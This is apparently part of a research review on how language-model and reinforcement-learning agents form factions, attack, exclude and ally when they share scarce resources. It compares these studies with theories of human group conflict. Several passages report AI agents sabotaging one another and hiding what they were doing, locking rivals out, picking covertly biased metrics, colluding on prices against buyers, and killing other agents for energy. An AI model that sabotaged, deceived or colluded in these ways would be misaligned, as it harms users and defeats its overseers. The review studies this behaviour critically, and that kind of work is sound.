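The library result illustrates a general objection to this research. Language models are trained on text about bars, teams and rival groups, and about the experiments that social scientists have run on them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents may therefore be reproducing known results instead of organising themselves. They criticised an experiment in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word and the whole population came to share one. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many also predicted how the game would end.

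*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations with language models and found that six recent models could identify the experiment's purpose from its instructions in 65% of cases. About half of the prompts constrained the outcome in advance. When the auditors repeated five well-known experiments with better controls, the reported group effects often vanished or reversed.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), whose work Barrie and Törnberg had criticised, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising a game does not determine what a population will do in it. They point out that no textbook specifies which of two equivalent words should win. Small committed minorities could also overturn a word that everyone else had adopted, which would not happen if agents were following a memorised script.

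The experiments on factions differ in how well they rule out the possibility that agents are repeating what they learned from training text. Del Giudice and colleagues' tests with shuffled labels and colour names show that their agents were not acting on what they had read about particular models. But the agents may still have learned from human writing that those who share a label are on the same side, and changing the labels cannot rule that out.

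Chen's reversed histories answer the objection more fully. Every model favoured the other side after seeing its own group do so, whereas an agent reciting the standard finding about minimal groups would have favoured its own side whatever it had seen. Agents might instead continue whatever pattern the prompt contains, but that can't fully explain Astra's behaviour, because Astra followed other agents' past choices and ignored a record of its own choices.

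The Flag Game has the strongest control, because the experimenters decide what each agent sees. They gave one agent in a group of eight a more informative piece of the German flag and left the order of conversations unchanged. Over ten runs, this raised the share of correct answers by an average of 40 percentage points, which would not happen if the agents were repeating a memorised outcome. In groups of 128, giving better pieces to the same fraction of agents raised the share by only about 17 points.

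Whether a split comes from training data matters a great deal for claims about human society. Someone running a system of agents must deal with the split either way, and needs to know whether it depends on the exact wording of the prompt. In Chen's study, that dependence varied by model. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero, but on nine stronger models the effect stayed above two points under all four wordings.

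## Aggression, exclusion and alliances when resources run short

In the bar and road games, agents can harm one another only by turning up at the wrong time. Other simulations let agents attack or exclude rivals and do favours for chosen partners. Agents in these simulations were often hostile as individuals but seldom formed lasting groups. Resources were scarce in many of these simulations, but few experiments varied the scarcity, so the evidence that shortage causes aggression is weaker than it seems.

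### Learning to attack

The earliest of these experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with random actions and gradually comes to repeat those that earn rewards. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two agents play a game called Gathering. Each agent earned a point for every apple it collected, and apples grew back after a fixed delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Hits earned no points, but the attacker had all the apples to itself while the rival was gone.

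Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back, and so how scarce they were, and measured how often the two agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were extremely plentiful, attacking brought no benefit because one agent could not collect them all.

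Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

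Neither game could produce opposing groups because each had only two agents. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 agents on a larger map where the apples could run out. A picked apple had a 10% chance per step of growing back if more than four others remained close by, a 1% chance if only one or two did, and no chance if none did. A patch stripped bare therefore stayed bare until the game restarted. A hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

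At first the agents acted at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games, because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam, first when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. With some agents always out of play, fewer were harvesting and the apples had time to grow back. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the game.

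Aggression thus unintentionally reduced demand, much as a smaller population would have, but the resulting arrangement was not the best available. The average harvest was highest when five agents used the beam and seven did not. However, each agent always did better by using the beam, so all 12 would use it in equilibrium.

Agents also learned to exclude one another. When only one of the 12 could fire, it guarded a small territory and harvested it sustainably while the other 11 stripped the rest of the map. When all 12 could fire, harvests were more unequal on maps with walled areas that had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard such an area took most of the apples for a long time, and on a map where one area was richer than the others, its rivals never caught up. Single agents, rather than groups, held these territories. Perolat and colleagues varied the walls and which agents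 could fire, but the scarcity came from the agents' own harvesting.

### Attacks among language models

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models a similar choice. Their simulated world is modeled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Agents spend energy at every step, gain 50 units from each food source and die when their energy runs out. They can move, talk, reproduce, share energy, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The agents' prompt includes no goal. In the main world, which held up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini agents shared little and did not attack.

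In a separate test, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and had no food. Standing still used one unit per step, so each agent could live for about 20 steps, and killing the other could add at most about 20 more. GPT-4o agents had the highest attack rate in the study, 83.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of their trials. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

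The averages and standard deviations reported with these percentages fit only six trials per model, so 83.3% means five out of six. Adding a sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attacks to one in six. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time, so the result is not conclusive. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o has a genuine survival instinct, which the game wording switches off. But GPT-4o could also have been continuing a survival story under the original prompt and a story about a game under the modified one.

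The test also does not isolate the effect of scarcity, because it removed the food but also reduced the population to two and fixed a low starting energy, with no matching test of two agents with food. The claim that larger models are more aggressive is doubtful, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*TerraLingua* (2026) compares scarce with plentiful food and reports more group aggression when food was plentiful. Each run began with 20 agents on a grid, all using the same DeepSeek model but with different personality traits. Agents could live for up to 100 steps, during which they could move, talk, reproduce, leave written notes, and give energy to a neighbour or take it. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps, and Claude models labelled the behaviour in the logs. With plentiful food, some agents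 defended an area and repeatedly took energy from others that entered it. The paper argues that abundance removed the pressure to cooperate.

However, in the runs with plentiful food, the food was also spread evenly instead of concentrated in a few places as in the main runs, and agents saw their last 20 steps instead of one. The longer memory can't be the whole explanation, because a scarce-food condition with the same memory had less group aggression. But the amount of food and its location changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Agents with plentiful food also had only 68% of their interactions within their own group, compared with about 92% in the main runs, so they had more opportunities to clash with outsiders.

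The populations with plentiful food also survived for less time, averaging 419 steps compared with 755 for those with scarce food and the same memory. When researchers counted aggression by individual rather than by group, it was highest in a scarce-food condition where agents could not read one another's notes. Being able to share information may therefore matter as much as the food supply.

The company Emergence AI let agents run for longer, in five parallel societies meant to last 15 days. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave all five the same roles and starting conditions and changed only the models. According to aigovernancelead's newsletter post *Emergence World*, each society had ten agents, which needed a currency called ComputeCredits to survive. They could propose laws and vote on them, and they had over 120 tools, including destructive ones such as arson.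 The figures in the table come from Gadget Review's *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society*, except for the number of crimes in the GPT-5 mini society and both entries for the mixed society, which come from alphai.cz (2026).

| Model | Crimes | Fate of the society |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All agents survived |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | Died out after seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Died out on day four |
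| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Lasted 15 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |

The crime totals are misleading because the societies lasted for different lengths of time. Assuming ten agents were alive every day, the Grok and Gemini societies both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The true Grok rate must have been higher because agents were dying along the way, but the gap between 183 and 683 total crimes mostly reflects how long each society survived. The GPT-5 mini society had almost no crime but still died out, which Gadget Review attributes to agents neglecting their basic needs.

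Resources were scarce in these societies, but Akkil and colleagues did not vary how scarce they were. They also ran only one society per model, so we can't tell how much of the difference between societies came from the model and how much from chance events early on. The crime totals don't show whether agents mainly attacked members of other groups.

### Incompatible goals and scarce capacity

Agents can also fight when nothing is in short supply. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite one program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several models.

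All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, protected their own and disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide.

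A truce of this kind ended 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But agents running Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the programming languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two then conceded.

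The agents had incompatible goals for the same program, so a faster computer would not have ended this dispute. Consistent instructions or a separate copy of the program for each agent might have prevented it.

A second experiment by Anthropic involved a real shortage of capacity. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, but their goals were compatible because any job could run without spoiling another. With no way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

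The agents overloaded the system because they all found the same way to get ahead, as when the simulated commuters all chose the same road. This didn't require any hostility. More bandwidth or an agreed limit on requests would have helped, but neither would have settled the argument over programming languages. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how readily the model cooperates.

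Both experiments used copies of one model, so neither conflict required different kinds of agent. The copies in the first experiment fought because they had different instructions, while those in the second interfered with one another because they behaved alike.

### Alliances against a third agent

Three agents that each want a different language have little reason to form an alliance, since only one can win. An alliance makes sense when two agents can both gain at the expense of a third, though even then they may not learn to form one.

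*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies simple games in which three players compete for a fixed prize. In Odd One Out, each player picks 0 or 1. A player that picks differently from the other two wins the whole prize, and if all three pick the same number, they share it. This is the three-player minority game, except that in the standard version nobody wins when all three pick the same number.

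Suppose one player picks 0 every time. The table shows what another player earns, depending on its own choice and its potential ally's.

| | Ally picks 0 | Ally picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Player picks 1 | 1 | 0 |

Picking 1 is never worse and sometimes better, so both players learn to pick 1. The stubborn player is then the odd one out and wins every prize. If the other two took turns picking 1, each would win half the time. Without taking turns, they could still average 3/8 each by independently picking 0 three-quarters of the time. But each would be tempted to pick 1 more often, and when Hughes and colleagues simulated the learning process, both players' earnings moved towards zero.

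In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, the third player had at least one fixed way of playing that put the other two in a dilemma, where both would gain by cooperating but each had a reason not to. A proposed remedy is to let agents offer one another enforceable contracts. In a simple model of economic competition, agents with contracts did better than agents without them. The experiments held the size of the prize constant, so they don't show whether scarcity makes alliances more likely.

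Language-model agents have formed an alliance without contracts. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three agents, A, B and C, shared one graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each and later hours cost $150 each. Every agent started with $180, just enough for a first stage at the lower price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. The $500 was enough for a second stage at the lower price but not at the higher price, which came to $600.

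The agents queued in the order A, B, C. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, A tended to move C ahead of B, and C then returned the favour. The next table compares the results with those for a plain queue, which were calculated from the rules, not observed in the experiment.

| | Order of stages in the cheap hours | Cheap hours used | Agents that finished both stages |
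|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queue, no favours | A, B, C | 18 | None |
| Free favours | A, C, A, C | 20 | A and C |
| Favours cost $80 | A, C, A | 16 | A |

Huang and colleagues classify the result with free favours as a failure, because A and C used all the cheap hours and B could not finish. But 20 cheap hours are only enough for two ten-hour jobs. In a plain queue, all three agents would have completed their first stage and none could have afforded the second. The alliance unfairly excluded B, but it fitted within capacity and made better use of the resource, finishing two jobs instead of none.

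Charging $80 for a favour made the alliance temporary and reduced the number of failures, as defined by Huang and colleagues. In the sequence they describe, the fee stopped A and C from monopolising the cheap hours but did not help B. B's first stage needed six hours and only four cheap ones remained. At the higher price, that stage would have cost $900.

A helped C in four of six trials and never helped B, which was already next in line, so the order of the queue determined its ally. In some trials A wrote that it was creating an ally, but in others it said it was moving C only to unsettle its competitors without losing anything itself. Huang and colleagues varied the price of favours but kept the number of cheap hours fixed, so this experiment also does not show the effect of scarcity.

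Agents can also ally with all their competitors at once. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched prices through a public list. In a similar market run by Huang and colleagues, three sellers kept prices high in only four of 15 runs, and three of those four used a prompt that stressed patience and long-term rewards. These agreements worked against buyers and did not divide the sellers into opposing groups.

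### How often lasting groups formed

Most of the hostility in these studies was between individuals. The apple gatherers guarded their territories alone, and the alliance over the graphics processor lasted for a few favours within one schedule. Anthropic sorted its episodes into those that ended by force, by agents giving up, by a truce among all three, or not at all. These categories would not show whether two agents had joined against the third for a while.

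Masumori and Ikegami describe "distinct social groups" in a version of their world with two rich patches of food. They measured whether agents in the same part of the map moved in the same direction at the same time, and sometimes many did. But agents that can see the same food will often head the same way even without any bond. The measure doesn't show that agents favoured those in their own patch or attacked those in the other.

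*TerraLingua* has the best evidence of lasting groups, although its method may also find groups where none exist. An algorithm grouped closely tied agents using all their interactions over a run, so some members of a community had never been alive at the same time. Each message added 0.5 to the strength of a tie, a gift of energy added 1, an exchange of notes added 5, and a parent's link to its offspring added 10. Because one birth counted as much as 20 messages, some of these communities may be little more than families. The algorithm also did not distinguish friendly ties from hostile ones, so an agent that kept stealing from another could be placed in the same community as its victim.

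Still, members of a community tended to read the same notes. On average, about 41% of the agents in a community read a given note from that community, compared with 6% of outsiders. Some of this gap must come from members living near one another, and communities were defined partly by who exchanged notes. But agents also extended and cited earlier notes, and in one community only its own members used them.

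In one run, the notes record something close to two opposing camps. A note at step 2,603 contained an order for all agents to report to a "command hub" and a threat against those that refused. Other notes, between steps 2,664 and 2,707, contained appeals for agents to pursue their own goals and cooperate freely, and a new note at step 2,790 repeated the threat. No agent could live for more than 100 steps, so the dispute continued after every agent alive at its start had died. The dispute was about obedience rather than food, and the notes don't establish who belonged to each side or whether membership was stable.

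## Comparison with models of social conflict and coalition formation

Psychologists, economists and physicists have different explanations for why people divide into hostile groups. In several of these explanations, two opposing camps form, as in the evolutionary minority game. But similar camps can have different causes, and the cause determines what would happen if the resource became more plentiful or the camps made peace.

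### A prize for one group, and groups with no prize

According to realistic conflict theory, groups become hostile when they want something that only one of them can have. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues tested this in 1954 on 22 boys at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Two groups of 11 first lived apart for about a week, and each developed its own leaders, customs and name. The researchers then held a tournament with prizes for the winning group only. The boys insulted one another, burned the other group's flag and raided its cabin. The hostility continued through shared meals but eased once the groups had to work together, for example to restore the camp's water supply.

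In realistic conflict theory, the agents are people who already belong to a group, and the limited resource is a prize that one group wins at the other's expense. The theory predicts that hostility will rise when the groups' goals conflict and fall when each group needs the other. However, every boy in the Robbers Cave experiment took part in a tournament between the two groups, so the experiment can't show how hostile the groups would have been without one.

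Henri Tajfel and colleagues removed the competition between groups in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). They told schoolboys that they had been put into two groups, supposedly based on a trivial preference between two painters. Each boy then divided money between an anonymous member of his own group and one of the other group, and gained nothing himself. The boys favoured their own group, and some gave it less than they could have because the option that gave it the most would have given the other group even more.

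Favouritism therefore does not require a shortage, though dividing money unequally is much milder than raiding a cabin. Language models show a similar bias, but Chen found that a group label alone had much less effect when giving was costly.

### Favouritism that spreads by inheritance

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Hammond and Axelrod simulated agents that live on a grid and reproduce. Each agent has one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Helping slightly lowers the helper's chance of reproducing and raises the recipient's by three times as much. Offspring settle next to their parents. After 2,000 rounds, about three-quarters of the agents helped only their own colour.

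The model predicts that favouritism towards agents of the same colour can evolve without a prize to fight over. Neighbours of the same colour are often relatives with the same rules, so helping them spreads those rules. The limited resource is space for offspring, and the worst an agent can do to an outsider is refuse to help.

Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouritism lets groups sustain cooperation. But Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that agents cooperated more when he removed the groups from the model. Group colours explain whom agents help but aren't needed for cooperation.

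Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, added fighting between groups. Their agents live in small groups like those of early humans and can inherit two traits, altruism and parochialism. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Parochial agents are hostile to outsiders and miss out on the gains from dealing with them. Agents with both traits fight for their group. A group with more fighters is more likely to win a war, and the winners' descendants take over the losers' territory.

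Parochialism and altruism are each a disadvantage alone, but together they can spread when agents with both traits win wars. The simulated populations tended to have either many parochial altruists and frequent wars, or many tolerant, selfish agents and peace. Territory is scarce in that one group can expand only if another shrinks.

### When dealing with outsiders becomes too risky

Hard times can also divide a population that has no shared resource to compete for. *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2018) models people who repeatedly choose between dealing with their own group and dealing with outsiders. Outsiders offer more because they bring different knowledge, but deals with them fail more often. People copy those who are doing well.

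In the main example, a deal within the group always earns 0.5, while a deal with an outsider earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Five deals within the group therefore earn exactly 2.5. Five deals with outsiders earn 3 on average, but the total varies. The table shows the calculated chance of earning at least a given minimum, below which an agent is ruined. This sharp cut-off is a simplification, as the paper uses a smooth curve.

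| Minimum income | Five deals within the group | Five deals with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 91% |
| 2.4 | 100% | 68% |
| 3 | 0% | 68% |
| 4 | 0% | 34% |

In good times, the minimum people need from their deals to stay solvent is low, so dealing with outsiders is almost safe and earns more. As the economy declines, that minimum rises, and the certain 2.5 from dealing with people's own group becomes more attractive. Once even 2.5 is too little, only a gamble on outsiders can keep anyone solvent, which Stewart and colleagues call "gambling for redemption".

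The division can outlast the hard times because a deal with an outsider also needs the outsider's consent. If everyone chooses their own group with probability p, an attempt to deal with an outsider succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − p). When p exceeds one-sixth, the average gain from an attempt falls below 0.5, and even people with no fear of ruin do better by staying within their group. Everyone would still gain if all reached out at once. Rising inequality has the same effect when it pushes poorer people towards ruin, because the rest then copy their caution or find fewer willing partners.

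Stewart and colleagues contrast their model with realistic conflict theory. Nobody in their model competes with the other group, and scarcity matters only because it makes failure more dangerous. They also report that, in surveys around the 2008 to 2016 presidential elections, dislike of the opposing party was stronger in US states with more unequal incomes. That correlation fits their model, but it fits direct competition for jobs or public money equally well.

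### Telling language models that they are under threat

Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, to safety and resources, from symbolic ones, to values and traditions. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, varied the two separately among 25 language-model agents in a virtual town. They split the agents at random into two groups with no history and let them plan, move about and talk for three simulated days. Each agent's perceptions and memory included statements that the other group did or did not pose a realistic threat, and did or did not pose a symbolic one. They ran each of the four combinations ten times.

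Another language model counted the hostile actions. The statistical analysis gave coefficients of 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for their interaction. If the analysis codes each threat as 0 or 1, realistic threat raised the rate of hostile actions by about 39%, symbolic threat by 17%, and both together by 40%. Symbolic threat therefore added almost nothing once agents believed they were in physical danger. Hostility peaked early and then declined, although the threatening statements continued.

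These agents faced no actual shortage. The prompt named an enemy and described their feelings about it, so the experiment tests how a model behaves when told it is afraid. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because agents in the other conditions were explicitly told there was no threat, instead of being told nothing about one.

Abdurahman and colleagues chose a Mistral model because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed the hostility completely or refused to produce it. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

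Measurements inside the model don't clearly support ranking realistic threat above symbolic threat either. One pattern of internal activity separates hostile responses from peaceful ones, and statements of symbolic threat matched it more closely than statements of realistic threat. Artificially adding the activity associated with symbolic threat also raised hostility slightly more than adding the activity associated with realistic threat. Realistic threat dominated only in the town, where agents had memories, plans and other agents to react to.

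### Friends, enemies and the triangle rule

Unlike these models, structural balance theory explains why people who start with a mix of friendships and rivalries should end up in exactly two camps, and it does so without assuming a prize or a threat. Its agents can be people, firms or countries, and each pair is either friendly (+) or hostile (−). A triangle of agents is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive, which means it has either three friendships or one.

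Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance*, give the example of Anna, who is friends with both Bill and Carl, while Bill and Carl dislike each other. The product of the three signs, (+)(+)(−), is negative. Anna may reconcile the other two, or one of them may turn her against the other. If all three are rivals, the product is again negative, and two of them have a reason to join forces against the third.

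We can turn this into a process by giving each relationship a strength, positive for friendship and negative for hostility, that changes at a rate equal to the product of the other two strengths. Suppose that Anna–Bill is 0.6, Anna–Carl is 0.5 and Bill–Carl is −0.2. Bill and Carl then grow closer at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while Anna's friendships with Bill and Carl weaken at rates of 0.10 and 0.12 respectively. In an unbalanced triangle, the squares of all three strengths shrink at the same rate, so the weakest relationship reaches zero first and changes sign. After that, all three grow stronger.

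| Anna–Bill | Anna–Carl | Bill–Carl | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | All three become friends |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | Anna and Bill turn against Carl |
| −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | Anna and Carl join against Bill |

In a larger network, each pair belongs to many triangles, and the model adds up their effects:

Rate of change of xᵢⱼ = sum over all k of xᵢₖ × xₖⱼ

In the model by Marvel and colleagues, two agents grow closer if they mostly agree about others and further apart if they mostly disagree. They proved that from almost any random start, a large network ends up either as one friendly camp or as two camps that are friendly inside and hostile to each other. If the average starting relationship is positive, nearly everyone joins one camp. If it is zero, two camps of about equal size form. The network also splits in two if the average is negative, and simulations suggest that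 the camps are again about equal.

The result assumes that feelings are mutual. *Social Balance and the Bernoulli Equation* (2017) shows that without this assumption the same equation generally produces four factions, and in two of them the members dislike one another.

Marvel and colleagues tried the model on a karate club that split in two, and it placed 33 of the 34 members correctly. But the data covered only how often members met socially, so they had to subtract a constant to create hostile ties, choosing the smallest constant that gave this result. With data from 1939, the model also put 15 of 17 countries on the correct side in the Second World War.

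*Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds the strongest evidence for the stability of individual triangles and the weakest for balance across whole systems. Among countries, balanced triangles last longer than unbalanced ones, but unbalanced triangles show little tendency to become balanced. Between 1946 and 1999, imbalance in the international system rose and fell with no trend towards two blocs.

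Researchers seldom observe friendship between countries directly, so they infer it from alliances, disputes or similar votes. This kind of inference can mislead anyone who applies the theory to capacity games. If one pair of agents always does the opposite of another pair, the correlations between their choices look like a perfectly balanced network of two hostile camps, even though no agent knows that the others exist.

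### Choosing sides by size and affinity

Axelrod and Bennett's *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993) also predicts which side each country joins, but it keeps the relationships fixed and lets the countries move. Every country has a size, and every pair has a propensity, a positive or negative number for how well the two get along, based on things like religion, border disputes and past wars. The energy of an arrangement is

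Energy = sum over all pairs of size × size × propensity × distance

where the distance is 0 for countries on the same side and 1 for countries on opposite sides. Separating friends raises the energy and separating enemies lowers it. Countries change sides one at a time whenever this reduces the energy, until no single move helps.

For example, suppose that a small country gets along equally well with two others, of sizes 3 and 2, which are enemies of each other. It joins the larger one, because opposing the larger friend would be worse for it. Seventeen countries can divide into two sides (one possibly empty) in 65,536 ways, and a search of this kind may stop at a division that is stable but not the best. As Marvel and colleagues note, Axelrod and Bennett's method misplaced only Portugal with the 1939 data.

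In the landscape theory of aggregation, scarcity matters only if a dispute over resources has already made two countries enemies. *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (Galam, 1998) objects that the model does not produce most of the results claimed for it. Even if the model divides the wartime countries correctly, this is limited evidence for it, because it is a single case and the researchers knew the outcome when they chose what to measure.

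### Three players and one prize

Landscape theory lets countries choose sides but doesn't say how the winners will divide what they gain. Coalition theory starts from that division. An agreement is stable in the usual sense if no group of players could break away and make all its members better off. (Economists call the set of such agreements the core.)

Suppose three players, A, B and C, share a prize of 90, and any two of them can take all of it. An equal split gives each 30. A and B can do better by excluding C and taking 45 each. C can then offer A 50 and keep 40, and B can respond by offering either of them more.

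This never settles. In a stable agreement, each pair would need at least 90 between them, or they would break away. Adding the three conditions gives

(A + B) + (B + C) + (A + C) ≥ 270

so A + B + C would have to be at least 135, but the prize is only 90. If a pair could take no more than 60 by themselves, the equal split would be stable. Whether a coalition lasts thus depends on how much a part of the group can win without the rest, as well as on the size of the prize.

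If A and B can sign a binding contract for 45 each, C's offers no longer matter. Without one, A and B have a conflict of their own after defeating C, because each wants the whole prize. The standard contest model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how much they can lose by fighting over it. Each side chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The table gives the calculated equilibrium for the same prize of 90.

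| | Allies' chance of winning | Expected gain for A and B, each | Expected gain for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fights alone | – | 10 | 10 |
| A and B are allies and agree to share equally | 33% | 10 | 40 |
| A and B are allies and then fight each other | 20% | 2.7 | 57.6 |

When three players each fight alone for a prize of 90, each spends 20 for a one-third chance of winning. If A and B ally against C and agree to split the prize equally, each fights for only 45 and benefits from the other's effort, so together they spend just 10 against C's 20. If A and B will instead fight each other for the prize after beating C, each expects to spend another 22.5 in that second contest and to gain only 22.5 after subtracting that spending. They then have so little to gain from beating C that C usually wins.

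In this model the alliance never benefits its members, so members of real alliances must gain something that the model leaves out. Their combined effort may be more effective than the sum of their separate efforts, or they may share the burden of defence. When the prize goes to whichever side makes more effort, a common enemy is not enough to hold an alliance together.

Vaccario and colleagues describe two results on war. König and colleagues calculated that an armed group in a given network of allies and enemies should fight harder when its enemies are stronger and less hard when its allies are stronger. Their fitted model reproduced estimates of the violence in the Second Congo War. Jackson and Nei let countries form and drop alliances, and found no network that was both stable and free of war unless trade made it costly to attack a trading partner.

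### Groups that merge and break up

Fusion–fission models describe how groups merge and break up, without assuming anything about what the groups want. In a common version, the population starts as single individuals. At each step, the model picks a group, with larger groups more likely to be picked. That group usually merges with another picked in the same way, but occasionally it breaks up completely into individuals.

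When break-ups are rare and the population is large, the number of groups of size s is roughly proportional to s^(−2.5), up to a maximum size. Groups of two are about 316 times as common as groups of 20. In *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency* (2009), Bohorquez, Johnson and colleagues found similar patterns in the number of casualties per attack in several wars, and attributed them to insurgent groups repeatedly merging and scattering.

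In this model, a group is whichever agents are together at a given moment, and scarcity has no role. The model predicts how many groups of each size there will be, but not who opposes whom. Its match with casualty figures is indirect evidence, because other processes also produce such distributions. The number of people killed in an attack also may not reflect the size of the group that carried it out.

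Johnson also describes fission and fusion in the 2026 experiment with seven agents. All seven begin in one faction, which soon divides. After that, the factions' labels keep changing while their sizes stay fairly constant. Seven agents are far too few to test a prediction about the distribution of sizes. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) uses the same term, but its "groups" are clusters of words, represented as vectors, inside a single language model.

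### What carries over to capacity games

In the Robbers Cave experiment, a boy gained when the others in his group played well, whereas an agent in a crowd gains when the other members of its crowd go elsewhere. Those members try to use the resource in the same rounds as the agent does, while the opposing group stays away in those rounds, leaving room for the agent.

In Johnson's example, seven agents share a resource with a capacity of four. If a camp of three and a camp of four always do the opposite of each other, demand never exceeds four, and the two camps can take turns winning. If a mediator persuaded them to act as one, demand would be either zero or seven, and every attempt to use the resource would overload it. The remedy that worked at Robbers Cave would therefore do harm here. Keeping the camps apart helps only if each of them fits within capacity.

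The groups in capacity games also can't act like rival factions. The payoff depends on how many agents request access, not on which ones, so no agent can attack or exclude a particular rival. A successful agent can't pay another to stay away, so an alliance would have nothing to divide, and agents can't make binding agreements to take turns.

The incentives also differ from those in Stewart and colleagues' model, where keeping to one's own group becomes more rewarding as more people do it, which is why the division is so hard to reverse. In a capacity game, a choice generally becomes less rewarding as more agents make it, so agents in a group that grows too large start to lose.

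Some lessons from these models apply to agents that share a limited resource. Labels, kinship or a few early friendships can divide a population that has enough of everything, so the presence of groups is not evidence of scarcity. Individually sensible choices can also trap a population in a state that is worse for everybody. Coalition theory becomes relevant when agents can do one another favours, as when two of them shut a third out of the cheap hours on a shared graphics processor.

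Papers by Johnson and by Mori and Johnson compare their agents with the boys in *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's 1954 novel about schoolboys stranded on an island. In the novel, Jack wins followers by offering meat and protection. His group kills boys and raids the others' camp for the spectacles they use to light fires. Capacity games involve no recruiting, raiding or killing. The island also has plenty of fruit and pigs, so hunger does not drive the boys apart.

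In Johnson's experiment, the resemblance comes largely from the design. The paper matches the seven agents to characters in the book, but only as an illustration. Their dispositions start at equal intervals from 0 to 1, with three below one half, three above and one exactly in the middle. The program then moves disloyal agents to the faction whose disposition is closest to their own. One would expect two factions of three and one agent on its own from that starting point. One agent did join a faction of models from another family instead of its own family's faction, but it did so because of its disposition.

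Johnson sees another parallel in how some agents prosper while the system fails. But those agents win mostly by staying away from the overloaded resource, whereas Jack's hunters take what they want. The closest evidence from people, Leady's El Farol experiments, doesn't support the analogy either. The players copied one another and formed no tribes, which Johnson attributes to the experiments' design.

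## Ways to keep demand within capacity

When no coordinator assigns access, whoever installs the agents can still decide how they choose, what they pay, what they see and how similar they are. Each of these measures leaves some capacity unused, treats some agents unfairly or requires extra information.

### Random choice outside the model

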